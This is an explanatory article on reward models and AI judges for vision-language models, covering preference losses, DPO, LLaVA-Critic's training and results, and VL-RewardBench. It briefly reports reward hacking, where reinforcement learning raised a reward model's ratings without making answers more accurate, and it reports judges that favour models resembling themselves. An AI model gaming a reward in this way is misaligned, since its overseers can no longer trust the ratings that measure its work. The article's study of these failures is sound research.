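# Reward models and AI judges for vision-language models, late 2024

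## How a model judges answers about images

A vision-language model (VLM), also called an LVLM, LMM or MLLM in research papers, takes images and text as input and writes text. A user might ask it to describe a photograph or explain what a chart implies. Such questions have many acceptable answers, so a program cannot grade the responses against an answer key. Developers instead use a reward model to rate answers, then use the ratings to train or steer another model. Two works from late 2024 are central to the use of reward models with images: LLaVA-Critic, an open VLM trained to judge, and VL-RewardBench, a test of how often judges pick the better of two answers.

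### Why developers want a substitute for human raters

After general training on images and text, a VLM usually learns to imitate good example answers, without seeing bad ones to avoid. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) blamed this gap for hallucinations, which are statements about an image that the image does not support. In their human evaluation, even GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time, hallucinated in 45.9% of its answers. Training on preferences adds the missing bad examples. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and training moves the model towards the answers they chose. The image, the question and the two answers, with one labelled better, form a preference pair.

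Collecting human preference pairs takes money and time. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, paid $3,000 for 10,000 of them. The answers are also hard to compare, because good answers about a detailed image are long and each may be right where the other is wrong. Yu and colleagues found that annotators often could not agree on an overall ranking.

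Judging answers with a model costs far less than using human annotators. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V rate four answers on three criteria for about 0.4 cents in total. They put human annotation at roughly 45 times that price, but a table in the same paper implies 125 times, so the exact ratio is uncertain. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between text answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

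Developers use a reward model to rank VLMs by having it rate their answers to the same questions. They also use it to label training pairs. A VLM generates several answers to each question, and the reward model picks the better answer in each pair.

Reward models are also used for best-of-N sampling, which means generating N answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. This improves the output without changing the VLM. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, trained a reward model on 16,000 image descriptions in which people had marked the inaccurate passages. Using it to choose the best of 64 descriptions by the open model InstructBLIP lowered the hallucination rate by 55%, as measured by human checkers. An early version of the reward model classified sentences only as accurate or inaccurate, and it gave very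 high scores to subjective commentary because commentary is rarely plainly false. Gunjal and colleagues added a separate class for commentary to correct this.

### The scalar reward model

A scalar reward model takes an image, a question and one answer, and outputs a single number, r, rather than text. Developers build one from a trained VLM, whose last layer normally assigns a probability to every possible next word. They replace that layer with a small one that outputs r.

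Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two ratings. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the gap into a probability between 0 and 1. For each preference pair, training lowers this loss:

loss = −log σ( r(better) − r(worse) )

Suppose a photograph shows two red cups on a table. One answer describes the cups, and the other adds a cat that is not there. If the reward model gives the accurate answer 2.0 and the other 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. With the ratings reversed, the gap is −1.5, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Equal ratings give a loss of 0.69. Each training step changes the model to widen the gap in favour of the answer labelled better, and the gradient with respect to the gap is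 about four and a half times as large when the ratings are reversed.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' ratings. Ratings of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same loss as ratings of 2.0 and 0.5, so a rating is meaningful only when compared with the rating of another answer to the same question.

Once the reward model works, developers can use it in reinforcement learning. The VLM writes answers, the reward model rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely while penalizing the VLM for drifting far from the starting model.

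### The judge

A judge, also called a generative reward model, is a VLM that writes out its verdict on answers. The simplest judges need no extra training. A developer gives the VLM a prompt that contains the image, the question, one or more answers, and instructions on what to value. The VLM then writes an analysis and ends with a verdict in a fixed format, which a short program extracts.

In the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) distinguishes pointwise judging, in which the model scores one answer by itself, often from 1 to 5, from pairwise judging, in which it chooses the better of two. Zheng and colleagues noted that pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models. Comparing ten models on one question takes ten scores but 45 pairwise judgments, and comparing fifty takes 1,225. They also noted that pointwise scores may not separate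 two close answers and tend to shift when developers change the judge.

Judges that compare pairs of answers can show position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a certain place in the prompt, whatever its content. Zheng and colleagues tested text judges for this by showing them two similar answers and then swapping the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, chose whichever answer came first in 30%, and chose whichever came second in 5%. This was a hard test because the answers were nearly interchangeable. The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts match, which doubles the number of judgements.

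Position bias persists in current models, though its direction varies. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested VLM judges on answers meant to assist blind and low-vision people, pairing a sound answer with a copy that contained a planted error. When shown each pair in both orders, GPT-5.4 chose the first slot both times in 10.8% of pairs and the second in 2.9%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, chose the second slot both times in 50.5% of pairs and the first in 2.3%. A judge choosing at random would pick each slot both times in 25% of pairs, so Qwen's imbalance is more than noise. Among text judges, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports an average bias towards the first slot, and 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped.

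A written analysis takes longer to produce than a score alone, but it lets a developer see why a judge preferred an answer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs in *BaseReward* using the same training set-up, and neither was better on every test. Their scalar model, which gives only a score, ordered 42.9% of pairs about safety and bias correctly, worse than guessing, while a judge that reasoned at length reached 99.6%. On a set of general questions, the scalar model was ahead, 79.8% to 64.8%. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more safety data would narrow the gap on safety and bias, and they preferred the scalar design for reinforcement learning because it is simpler and faster.

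### From labelled pairs to a trained model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model in the loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the reinforcement learning problem described above, in which a model seeks high ratings and pays a penalty for drifting. They showed that at the exact solution one can read an answer's reward from the model's own probabilities. The reward equals a constant β times the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the answer has become, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. A further term depends only on the question, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers. Putting these ratios in place of r gives the DPO loss:

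loss = −log σ( β log[p(better)/p₀(better)] − β log[p(worse)/p₀(worse)] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, given the image and the question, and p₀ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. DPO makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely than they were at the start of training. It changes the model most on pairs that the model still ranks opposite to the label.

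At the start the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 if training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. The formula has no check on the label, so if a judge marked the wrong answer as better, training makes that answer more likely.

### What the image adds

A model judging an answer about an image must check each statement against the image, because a fluent, well-argued answer may still give the wrong colour or count. In text-only tasks, a judge can often reject a bad answer that contradicts itself or reasons poorly without such a check.

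Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how this check fails. They took correct answers and altered a visual detail while keeping the reasoning plausible. They then had a VLM judge between the versions and separately answer a direct question about the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged 30.5% of the pairs. In 14.0% of all pairs it also got the direct question wrong, so it had misread the image. In another 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly but still failed to prefer the accurate version. Better image perception alone would therefore not fix the problem, because a judge can follow an answer's text even when it contradicts what the judge can see. The same kinds of judge did much better when the altered answers also contained broken reasoning.

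A judge's misreadings of an image matter most when the model it judges makes the same ones. In 2023, Sun and colleagues built their reward model from the same fine-tuned VLM that they wanted to improve, and it sometimes missed that VLM's hallucinations. Reinforcement learning could then raise the ratings without making the answers more accurate, a failure known as reward hacking. To address this, they gave the reward model extra facts, such as five human-written captions, so that it no longer relied only on its own reading of the image.

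Using a judge from a different developer may not remove the overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested nine text judges on 39 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate. They also found that models' errors become more similar as the models improve. Their experiments used no images, but VLMs build on language models like these, and some also share image encoders.

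### Judges and preference data before October 2024

Sun and colleagues built LLaVA-RLHF, which they described as the first VLM trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They asked crowdworkers to prefer the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only to break ties. On MMHal-Bench, their hallucination test, the model trained on the resulting scalar rewards scored 60% higher than other models. They also penalised length, because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations.

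In December 2023, Yu and colleagues had annotators correct answers instead of ranking them. The annotators rewrote the false passages in about 1,400 answers, an average of 2.65 passages per answer. Each original and its corrected version formed a preference pair that differed only in the rewritten passages. Training with a variant of DPO that gave the corrected words extra weight reduced the object hallucination rate by 34.8%. The method beat LLaVA-RLHF with about a seventh of the annotated data, though a person still had to read every answer. This suggests that precise human feedback can help more than a larger amount of less precise feedback.

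VLFeedback is a preference dataset that uses GPT-4V in place of human annotators. Its first version appeared in 2023 with *Silkie*, which described human annotation at the dataset's scale as infeasible. In the later version by Li and colleagues, twelve VLMs answered 82,400 instructions, and GPT-4V rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. These ratings yielded 399,400 preference pairs. On a sample of 200 comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other.

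Li and colleagues then used DPO to train Qwen-VL-Chat, an open VLM, on these pairs. Its score on a test of perception rose from 1,439 to 1,540. The score fell to 1,334 when they always labelled the longest answer as better, and to 1,210 when they always favoured GPT-4V's own answer, so the ratings carried information beyond an answer's length and which model wrote it.

All of this relied on a closed commercial model that outsiders could not inspect. In *Prometheus-Vision*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) released what they described as the first open VLM specialised in evaluation. GPT-4V wrote most of the training material: 15,000 scoring rubrics for 5,000 images, and 150,000 answers, each with feedback and a score from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the open model LLaVA-1.5 to write the feedback and then the score. The paper gives two different correlations between the model's scores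 and human scores on LLaVA-Bench questions, 0.786 and 0.639. Neither figure is precise, because the comparison used only 15 of those questions.

### How well untrained judges agreed with people

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, February 2024) tested eleven VLMs as judges. The test used 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, including photographs, charts and mathematics problems. Six VLMs wrote about 17,000 answers, and six of the paper's authors judged them by hand. The eleven VLMs under test then scored single answers from 1 to 5, chose between two answers, and ranked batches of answers.

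| Judge | Pairs, ties left out (accuracy) | Pairs, ties included (accuracy) | Scores (correlation) | Batch ranking (distance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 77.3% | 63.6% | 0.490 | 0.361 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34b | 64.8% | 46.0% | 0.184 | 0.501 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 64.4% | 43.8% | 0.170 | 0.486 |
| Gemini | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.304 | 0.432 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13b | 50.4% | 38.4% | 0.225 | 0.597 |

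GPT-4V agreed with people fairly well when comparing pairs of answers, but much less when scoring or ranking them. The weakest model did no better than chance on pairs without ties. Scoring was unreliable partly because Gemini and the LLaVA models gave almost every answer about 4 out of 5. In batch ranking, LLaVA copied the sample order "ABCD" from its prompt in 88.2% of its responses. The judges also favored longer answers. When Chen and colleagues padded answers without changing their meaning, GPT-4V's scores rose by 0.6 points on average. Asking for three further steps of reasoning reduced hallucinations in the judges' analyses but lowered GPT-4V's accuracy on pairs without ties from 80.6% to 72.8% across ten of the datasets.

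On a sample of about a tenth of the data, GPT-4V chose the answer that people preferred in 86.8% of pairs without ties, even though it had no image. A written description of the image raised this only to 87.8%. Much of the agreement must have come from the wording of the answers, so a judge could reach high accuracy on these pairs while hardly using the image. Scoring depended more on what the image showed, since the description raised the correlation with human scores from 0.299 to 0.435.

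## How LLaVA-Critic was trained and what it achieved

In the test by Chen and colleagues, the best open model trailed GPT-4V by 12.5 points on pairs without ties. In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to close this gap with critic training, which means fine-tuning a VLM on examples of judgments so that it judges better. The team, from ByteDance and the University of Maryland, wanted a free replacement for GPT models, both for grading benchmark answers and for labelling preference pairs for training.

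### The training data

The dataset holds about 113,000 judgments on 46,000 images, and 72,782 of the judgments are pointwise. For the pointwise judgments, Xiong and colleagues took 18,915 questions with images from eight public datasets, including everyday photographs, text-heavy pictures and medical images. The answers being judged came from VLFeedback. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading VLM, wrote a reference answer where the grading instructions called for one.

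The grading instructions came from seven benchmarks that use a GPT model as judge: LLaVA-in-the-Wild, LLaVA-Wilder, WildVision-Bench, MM-Vet, MMHal-Bench, RefoMB and a captioning test called ImageDC. Xiong and colleagues added a question, an answer and, if needed, a reference to these instructions, and gave them to GPT-4o with the image. They then trained LLaVA-Critic to produce GPT-4o's score and written reason.

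The other 40,100 examples are pairwise comparisons for which verdicts already existed. Xiong and colleagues drew 20,000 pairs from VLFeedback in which GPT-4V's average ratings differed by more than 0.6 points, and 5,000 ties in which the ratings were identical on all three criteria. The remaining pairs came from the human-labelled data behind LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V. GPT-4o then wrote a reason for each verdict, whether it came from GPT-4V or from people.

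| Part of the data | Examples | Source of the verdict | Source of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 72,800 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| VLFeedback pairs | 20,000 | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
| VLFeedback ties | 5,000 | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
| LLaVA-RLHF pairs | 9,400 | People | GPT-4o |
| RLHF-V pairs | 5,700 | People | GPT-4o |

People therefore supplied about 13% of the verdicts and none of the reasons.

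One picture in the dataset, of a miniature train in a park, illustrates both formats. In the pointwise example, an answer describes four red cars travelling along a track. The target text contains a score of 85 out of 100 and an explanation that the train is standing still and that the answer leaves out a building and a fence. In the pairwise example, the same answer is compared with one that counts six cars, and the target text ranks the first answer higher because four is correct.

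### Fine-tuning the judge

Xiong and colleagues started from the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM. They chose a model that could already follow varied instructions about images, and treated judging as one more skill to add. They trained on the data once, in batches of 32, with a low learning rate of 0.000002.

Training uses ordinary next-word prediction. The model receives the image and the filled-in prompt, and the loss is the sum of −log p over every word of the target text, where p is the probability the model gave that word after reading everything before it. The target text contains a verdict of a few words and a reason of several sentences, so most of the words in the loss belong to the reason.

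In pointwise judging, LLaVA-Critic gives either the score or the reason first, depending on the benchmark's prompt. In the pairwise data, the preference always comes first, so the model picks a winner before explaining why. The explanation cannot change that choice, although training on explanations may have improved the model's choices in general.

Critic training did little harm to the model's ability to answer questions itself. The 7B version's score fell from 61.7 to 58.9 on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, but rose from 3.19 to 3.45 on MMHal-Bench, the hallucination test.

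### Agreement with GPT-4o and agreement with people

Xiong and colleagues ran three tests of LLaVA-Critic as a judge. For the first, they collected 14,174 answers by 13 VLMs on seven benchmarks and had both LLaVA-Critic and GPT-4o score them. They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. The grading prompts were of the same kinds as those in LLaVA-Critic's training data.

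The second test used 2,000 pairs of answers from WildVision Arena, a website where people compare answers from VLMs and vote for the better one. The third used the human scores and preferences from MLLM-as-a-Judge. LLaVA-Critic had not been trained on the tasks or prompts in MLLM-as-a-Judge.

| Judge | Correlation with GPT-4o's scores | WildVision pairs, ties left out | Correlation with human scores (MLLM-as-a-Judge) | MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, ties left out |
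|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.364 | 64.0% | 0.151 | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.732 | 72.2% | 0.314 | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.634 | 70.8% | 0.287 | 70.1% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.754 | 73.6% | 0.393 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | – | 73.4% | 0.439 | 73.6% |

The first column shows the largest gains. Before critic training, the 7B model often gave the same score whatever the answer, such as 6 on MMHal-Bench or "tie" on WildVision-Bench, so its scores could not track GPT-4o's. After training, it spread its scores as GPT-4o does. Its ranking of the 13 VLMs also moved much closer to GPT-4o's, with Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) rising from 0.603 to 0.911.

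On the WildVision pairs without ties, LLaVA-Critic-72B scored 0.2 points higher than GPT-4o, a difference of at most four pairs out of 2,000, so the two were level. When the test included ties, GPT-4o led 61.7% to 60.5%. Before critic training, the 72B model had already reached 70.8% without ties, so the training added less than three points at that size, compared with more than eight at 7B.

Correlations with human scores were much lower than correlations with GPT-4o's scores. A judge that imitates GPT-4o also imitates its mistakes. If GPT-4o overrates long answers, a judge that does the same will agree more with GPT-4o and less with humans. GPT-4o's own correlation with the human scores was only 0.439, which limits how well a judge can match human scores through imitation alone.

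If LLaVA-Critic's scores were related to people's scores only through its imitation of GPT-4o, its correlation with people would equal its correlation with GPT-4o multiplied by GPT-4o's correlation with people. For the 7B model, this rough calculation gives 0.732 × 0.439 = 0.32, close to the measured 0.314. For the 72B model it gives 0.33, below the measured 0.393. The two correlations come from different questions, so the match for the 7B model may be partly luck. But the 72B model seems to agree with people somewhat more than imitation would produce, and its correlation with people was already 0.287 before critic training.

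LLaVA-Critic-72B's agreement with human scores also varied with the type of image. Xiong and colleagues report correlations of 0.559 on images containing text and 0.545 on charts, about the same as GPT-4o's. On AI-generated pictures, its correlation was 0.146, compared with 0.341 for GPT-4o.

Small gaps on MLLM-as-a-Judge deserve little weight. The test's full evaluation code was not public, so Xiong and colleagues rebuilt it. In their version, GPT-4V got 71.7% of pairs right, compared with the 77.3% that Chen and colleagues reported. That 5.6-point difference is larger than the gap between LLaVA-Critic-72B and GPT-4o.

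### Which data mattered

To see what each kind of data contributed, Xiong and colleagues trained the 7B model on parts of the dataset and repeated the MLLM-as-a-Judge test.

| Training data | Correlation with human scores | Pairs, ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 55.0% |
| Pairwise only | 0.249 | 65.9% |
| Pointwise only | 0.311 | 66.4% |
| Both, without the tied pairs | 0.312 | 68.3% |
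| All | 0.314 | 68.9% |

Pointwise examples alone produced almost all of the gain in scoring, and they improved the choice between two answers slightly more than the pairwise examples did. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the absolute judgments in scores, which rankings lack. The pointwise set is also nearly twice as large, and the experiment did not control for size.

GPT-4o produced all the judgments in the pointwise set. Training on them raised agreement with people's choices by 11.4 points, so the judgments reflect some of what people prefer as well as GPT-4o's own tendencies.

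More data of the same kind helped only a little. An earlier version of the 7B model, trained on 53,000 examples from fewer sources, reached a correlation of 0.312 and an accuracy of 67.5%. The starting model mattered more. Xiong and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model underlying Prometheus-Vision, on their data. The resulting judge had a correlation of 0.228, compared with 0.213 for Prometheus-Vision. It also chose correctly in 65.6% of pairs without ties, whereas Prometheus-Vision could not follow instructions to compare two answers.

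### From verdicts to training pairs

For the second job, LLaVA-Critic labelled the data for DPO. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The VLM in training writes five answers to each question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. LLaVA-Critic compares every answer with every other in both orders, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 comparisons per question. Each comparison yields a score a(i, j), which rates answer j relative to answer i.
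3. A program adds up the scores into one total per answer and keeps the answers with the highest and lowest totals as a preference pair.
4. DPO trains the VLM on these pairs, and the improved VLM writes the answers for the next round.

Xiong and colleagues ran three rounds, using questions and images from LLaVA-RLHF. The total for answer i is:

r(i) = [sum of a(k, i) over all other answers k] − [sum of a(i, l) over all other answers l]

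When LLaVA-Critic compares answer i with each of the other answers, the first sum adds up the scores given to answer i, and the second adds up the scores given to the others. With a plus sign between the sums, answer i's total would rise whenever the other answers scored well.

Take the photograph of two red cups again, with three answers instead of five. Answer A describes the cups correctly, B adds a cat that is not there, and C reports one blue cup. Three answers make six comparisons, and suppose that the scores out of 10 are as follows:

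| | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to A | – | 5 | 3 |
| Relative to B | 9 | – | 4 |
| Relative to C | 9 | 7 | – |

- r(A) = (9 + 9) − (5 + 3) = 10
- r(B) = (5 + 7) − (9 + 4) = −1
- r(C) = (3 + 4) − (9 + 7) = −9

A becomes the better answer in the preference pair, C becomes the worse one, and the program discards B. The subtraction also removes a simple form of position bias. If LLaVA-Critic gave one extra point to whichever answer came second, every score in the table would rise by one and both sums would rise by two, so subtracting one sum from the other would give the same totals.

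### How much the critic improved training

Xiong and colleagues compared LLaVA-Critic with three other judges in the same loop: GPT-4o, the scalar reward model from LLaVA-RLHF, and the untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which in effect graded its own answers. The table gives the 7B model's scores after three rounds with each judge.

| Judge in the loop | WildVision-Bench | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Wilder | Video captions | LiveBench |
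|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 54.0 | 90.7 | 3.19 | 67.8 | 3.75 | 77.1 |
| Untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.6 | 98.6 | 3.79 | 70.9 | 3.77 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 64.1 | 97.5 | 4.01 | 70.3 | 3.84 | 83.1 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 67.3 | 100.3 | 3.91 | 71.6 | 3.87 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 100.6 | 3.79 | 71.3 | – | 86.4 |

LLaVA-Critic-7B beat the untrained judge on all six tests, but mostly by small margins. On WildVision-Bench, the score rose by 13.3 points with LLaVA-Critic and by 12.6 with the untrained model, so about 95% of the improvement did not depend on critic training. That share was a little over 80% on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, LLaVA-Wilder and MMHal-Bench. Critic training accounted for most of the gain only on video captions, where the whole gain was 0.12 points. Sampling several answers, comparing them in both orders and training on the best and worst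 evidently works well even with a weak judge. The 72B experiments had no untrained judge for comparison, so the effect of critic training at that size is unknown.

At 7B, LLaVA-RLHF's reward model did better than LLaVA-Critic on hallucinations, 4.01 to 3.91. It had been trained on judgments from people whom Sun and colleagues had told to put accuracy before helpfulness. At 72B, LLaVA-Critic did better, 3.77 to 3.67.

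Hallucination was also the weak point when Xiong and colleagues repeated the training on the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA-Critic raised the model's WildVision-Bench score from 20.4 to 29.2, more than any of four rival methods, but raised its score on MMHal-Bench, which measures hallucination, only from 1.94 to 2.07. RLAIF-V, a method that judges an answer sentence by sentence, reached 3.04 on MMHal-Bench. However, it used over three times as many questions and damaged other abilities, lowering the model's MM-Vet score from 31.1 to 26.7.

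MM-Vet tests combinations of skills such as reading text, recognising objects and doing arithmetic. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's MM-Vet score fell from 57.5 to 54.4 after DPO training with LLaVA-Critic as the judge. Nearly all of the loss came in the first round, and the score fell almost as far, to 54.8, with GPT-4o as the judge. The questions or the DPO training therefore probably caused the drop, rather than errors specific to LLaVA-Critic. The 72B model's score rose from 63.7 to 67.1.

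Xiong and colleagues also used LLaVA-Critic-7B for best-of-5 sampling with the 7B model trained with three rounds of DPO. This raised the score from 100.3 to 102.0 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild and from 71.6 to 74.8 on LLaVA-Wilder. The 3.2-point gain on LLaVA-Wilder is nearly as large as the 3.8 points gained there from all three rounds of DPO.

The strongest practical result is that LLaVA-Critic-7B gave training gains similar to GPT-4o's for much less money. Xiong and colleagues estimate that three rounds of labelling with GPT-4o would cost about $690, and they call their own judge cost-free, though a developer still has to pay for the computers that run it. The $690 also excludes what they paid for GPT-4o to write reasons for all 113,000 of LLaVA-Critic's training examples, a one-time cost that later users of the open model avoid.

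### GPT-made labels and GPT-graded tests

GPT models also grade at least four of the six benchmarks used to show these gains, according to Xiong and colleagues: LLaVA-in-the-Wild, LLaVA-Wilder, WildVision-Bench and MMHal-Bench. MM-Vet has a GPT grader too. The grader for LLaVA-in-the-Wild, MMHal-Bench and MM-Vet is a text-only model that is not given the image.

This makes the evidence partly circular. LLaVA-Critic learned from GPT-4o's judgments, the VLM learned from LLaVA-Critic's, and a GPT model then graded the VLM's answers, often with the same prompts that had produced LLaVA-Critic's training data. If GPT models score structured, detailed answers higher than people do, LLaVA-Critic would learn that bias and pass it on to the VLM, and the final scores would rise even if the answers were no more useful. Xiong and colleagues describe the answers after DPO as more structured and detailed,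 which fits both this explanation and a real improvement.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of favouritism in text models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. For each pair of judges, Li and colleagues averaged the two judges' win rates for a student, then calculated how far the win rate from the student's own teacher exceeded that average, as a percentage of the average. If GPT-4o's student won 60% of comparisons with GPT-4o judging and 40% with Gemini judging, the average would be 50% and the excess would be 10 percentage points, or 20% of the average.

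For GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess averaged 23.6% with Mistral-7B as the student and 27.9% with Qwen-2.5-14B. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. Favouritism is therefore common but depends on which judges one compares. The students here also copied the large models' answers directly. In Xiong and colleagues' loop, the VLM wrote its own answers and GPT-4o's preferences could affect only the choice among them, so the effect may well be weaker there.

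LLaVA-Critic's results provide some evidence against a purely circular explanation. On MMHal-Bench, which a GPT model grades, the reward model trained on human feedback produced a better VLM than LLaVA-Critic-7B or GPT-4o did. LLaVA-Critic also improved on the WildVision and MLLM-as-a-Judge tests, which used human labels.

Those two tests support LLaVA-Critic as a judge, but they do not show that people prefer the VLMs trained with it. Xiong and colleagues reported no human ratings of those VLMs' answers. Scores on benchmarks with fixed answer keys barely changed. After three rounds of training with LLaVA-Critic, the 7B model's score rose from 61.7 to 62.3 on MMStar and fell from 1,580 to 1,555 on the perception part of MME, which uses yes-or-no questions. These benchmarks cannot measure whether long descriptions became more helpful, so the results do not contradict the gains in visual chat.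 They do suggest that the training changed how the model wrote its answers more than how well it read images.

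## How the benchmarks were built and what judges scored

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also made VLFeedback, published *VL-RewardBench* in November, a month after LLaVA-Critic appeared. GPT-4o did considerably worse on this test than on the WildVision pairs. They argued that existing tests either took their labels from AI models, and so inherited those models' biases, or used questions too simple to tell strong judges apart. Their test has 1,250 preference pairs: 183 on general questions, 749 on hallucination and 318 on reasoning.

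### Pairs that four small models got wrong

For the general and hallucination categories, Li and colleagues started from pairs that already had labels. The general pairs came from 681 human-verified VLFeedback examples and 6,484 English examples from WildVision. The hallucination pairs came from RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and POVID, a dataset whose worse answers are accurate image descriptions with errors inserted. They then narrowed this pool in four steps:

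1. Four small VLMs (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B) judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order.
2. The majority of a model's three verdicts counted as its choice.
3. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if all four models had chosen the worse answer, which left 3,785 pairs.
4. Three of the authors, all graduate students, checked these by hand, and two more reviewed the result. This left 932 pairs.

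In the last step, the annotators removed pairs with a wrong label, pairs in which both answers were wrong, and pairs in which both were right and differed only in style. They also removed poor images and questions that needed more than graduate-level expertise. This step cut three quarters of the pairs. Selecting pairs that judges appear to get wrong tends to collect labelling errors, because a good judge will disagree with a wrong label. Without the manual check, the benchmark would have counted such correct judgements as mistakes.

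In one surviving pair, the question is how many sinks and mirrors a public restroom has. The better answer gives three of each. The worse one gives two sinks and four mirrors, and adds sensor taps and a set of hand dryers. Qwen2-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-90B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all chose the worse answer, and Claude's explanation praised its additional details.

### The reasoning pairs

Li and colleagues built the 318 reasoning pairs without this filter, using questions from MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, and MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. Both sets have answer keys but no preference pairs. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers, and Li and colleagues paired only answers whose lengths differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o then drafted a label and a reason for each of the 1,204 candidate pairs.

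Three authors checked the drafts against the answer key. They discarded a pair if both answers were wrong and preferred the correct answer if only one was right. If both were right, they preferred the one with more complete and logical reasoning. GPT-4o's draft could sway them most in this last case, because both answers matched the key. GPT-4o was later the best judge in this category by 6.3 points, while Gemini 1.5 Pro beat it in the other two. GPT-4o may have benefited from having helped write the answers and draft the labels.

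In the later conference version, Li and colleagues also measured agreement between annotators on a sample of 100 pairs, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 between individual annotators, with a mean of 0.70. If the annotators had chosen between two equally common labels, 0.70 would mean they agreed on 85% of pairs. The annotators discussed conflicting cases before settling them, but even a perfect judge might still disagree with some of the labels.

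### What the judges scored

Li and colleagues tested 16 VLMs. They gave each judge every pair five times, shuffled the order of the answers and took the majority verdict. The table shows half of the models.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall accuracy | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 67.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% | 62.4% |
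| Llama-3.2-90B | 42.6% | 57.3% | 61.7% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% | 34.5% | 58.2% | 41.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1% | 32.8% | 58.0% | 39.5% | 43.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 32.2% | 20.1% | 57.1% | 29.6% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6% | 19.1% | 51.1% | 28.3% | 33.9% |

Overall accuracy is the share of all pairs that a judge gets right, so it depends most on the hallucination category, which has 60% of the pairs. The macro average is the mean of the three category scores. For GPT-4o it is (49.1 + 67.6 + 70.5) / 3 = 62.4. Li and colleagues recommend the macro average because the categories differ so much in size, but it makes each general pair count about four times as much as a hallucination pair. With only 183 general pairs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The best general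 score, 50.8%, therefore can't be distinguished from guessing, and the 0.1-point gap in macro average between Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o is too small to rank them.

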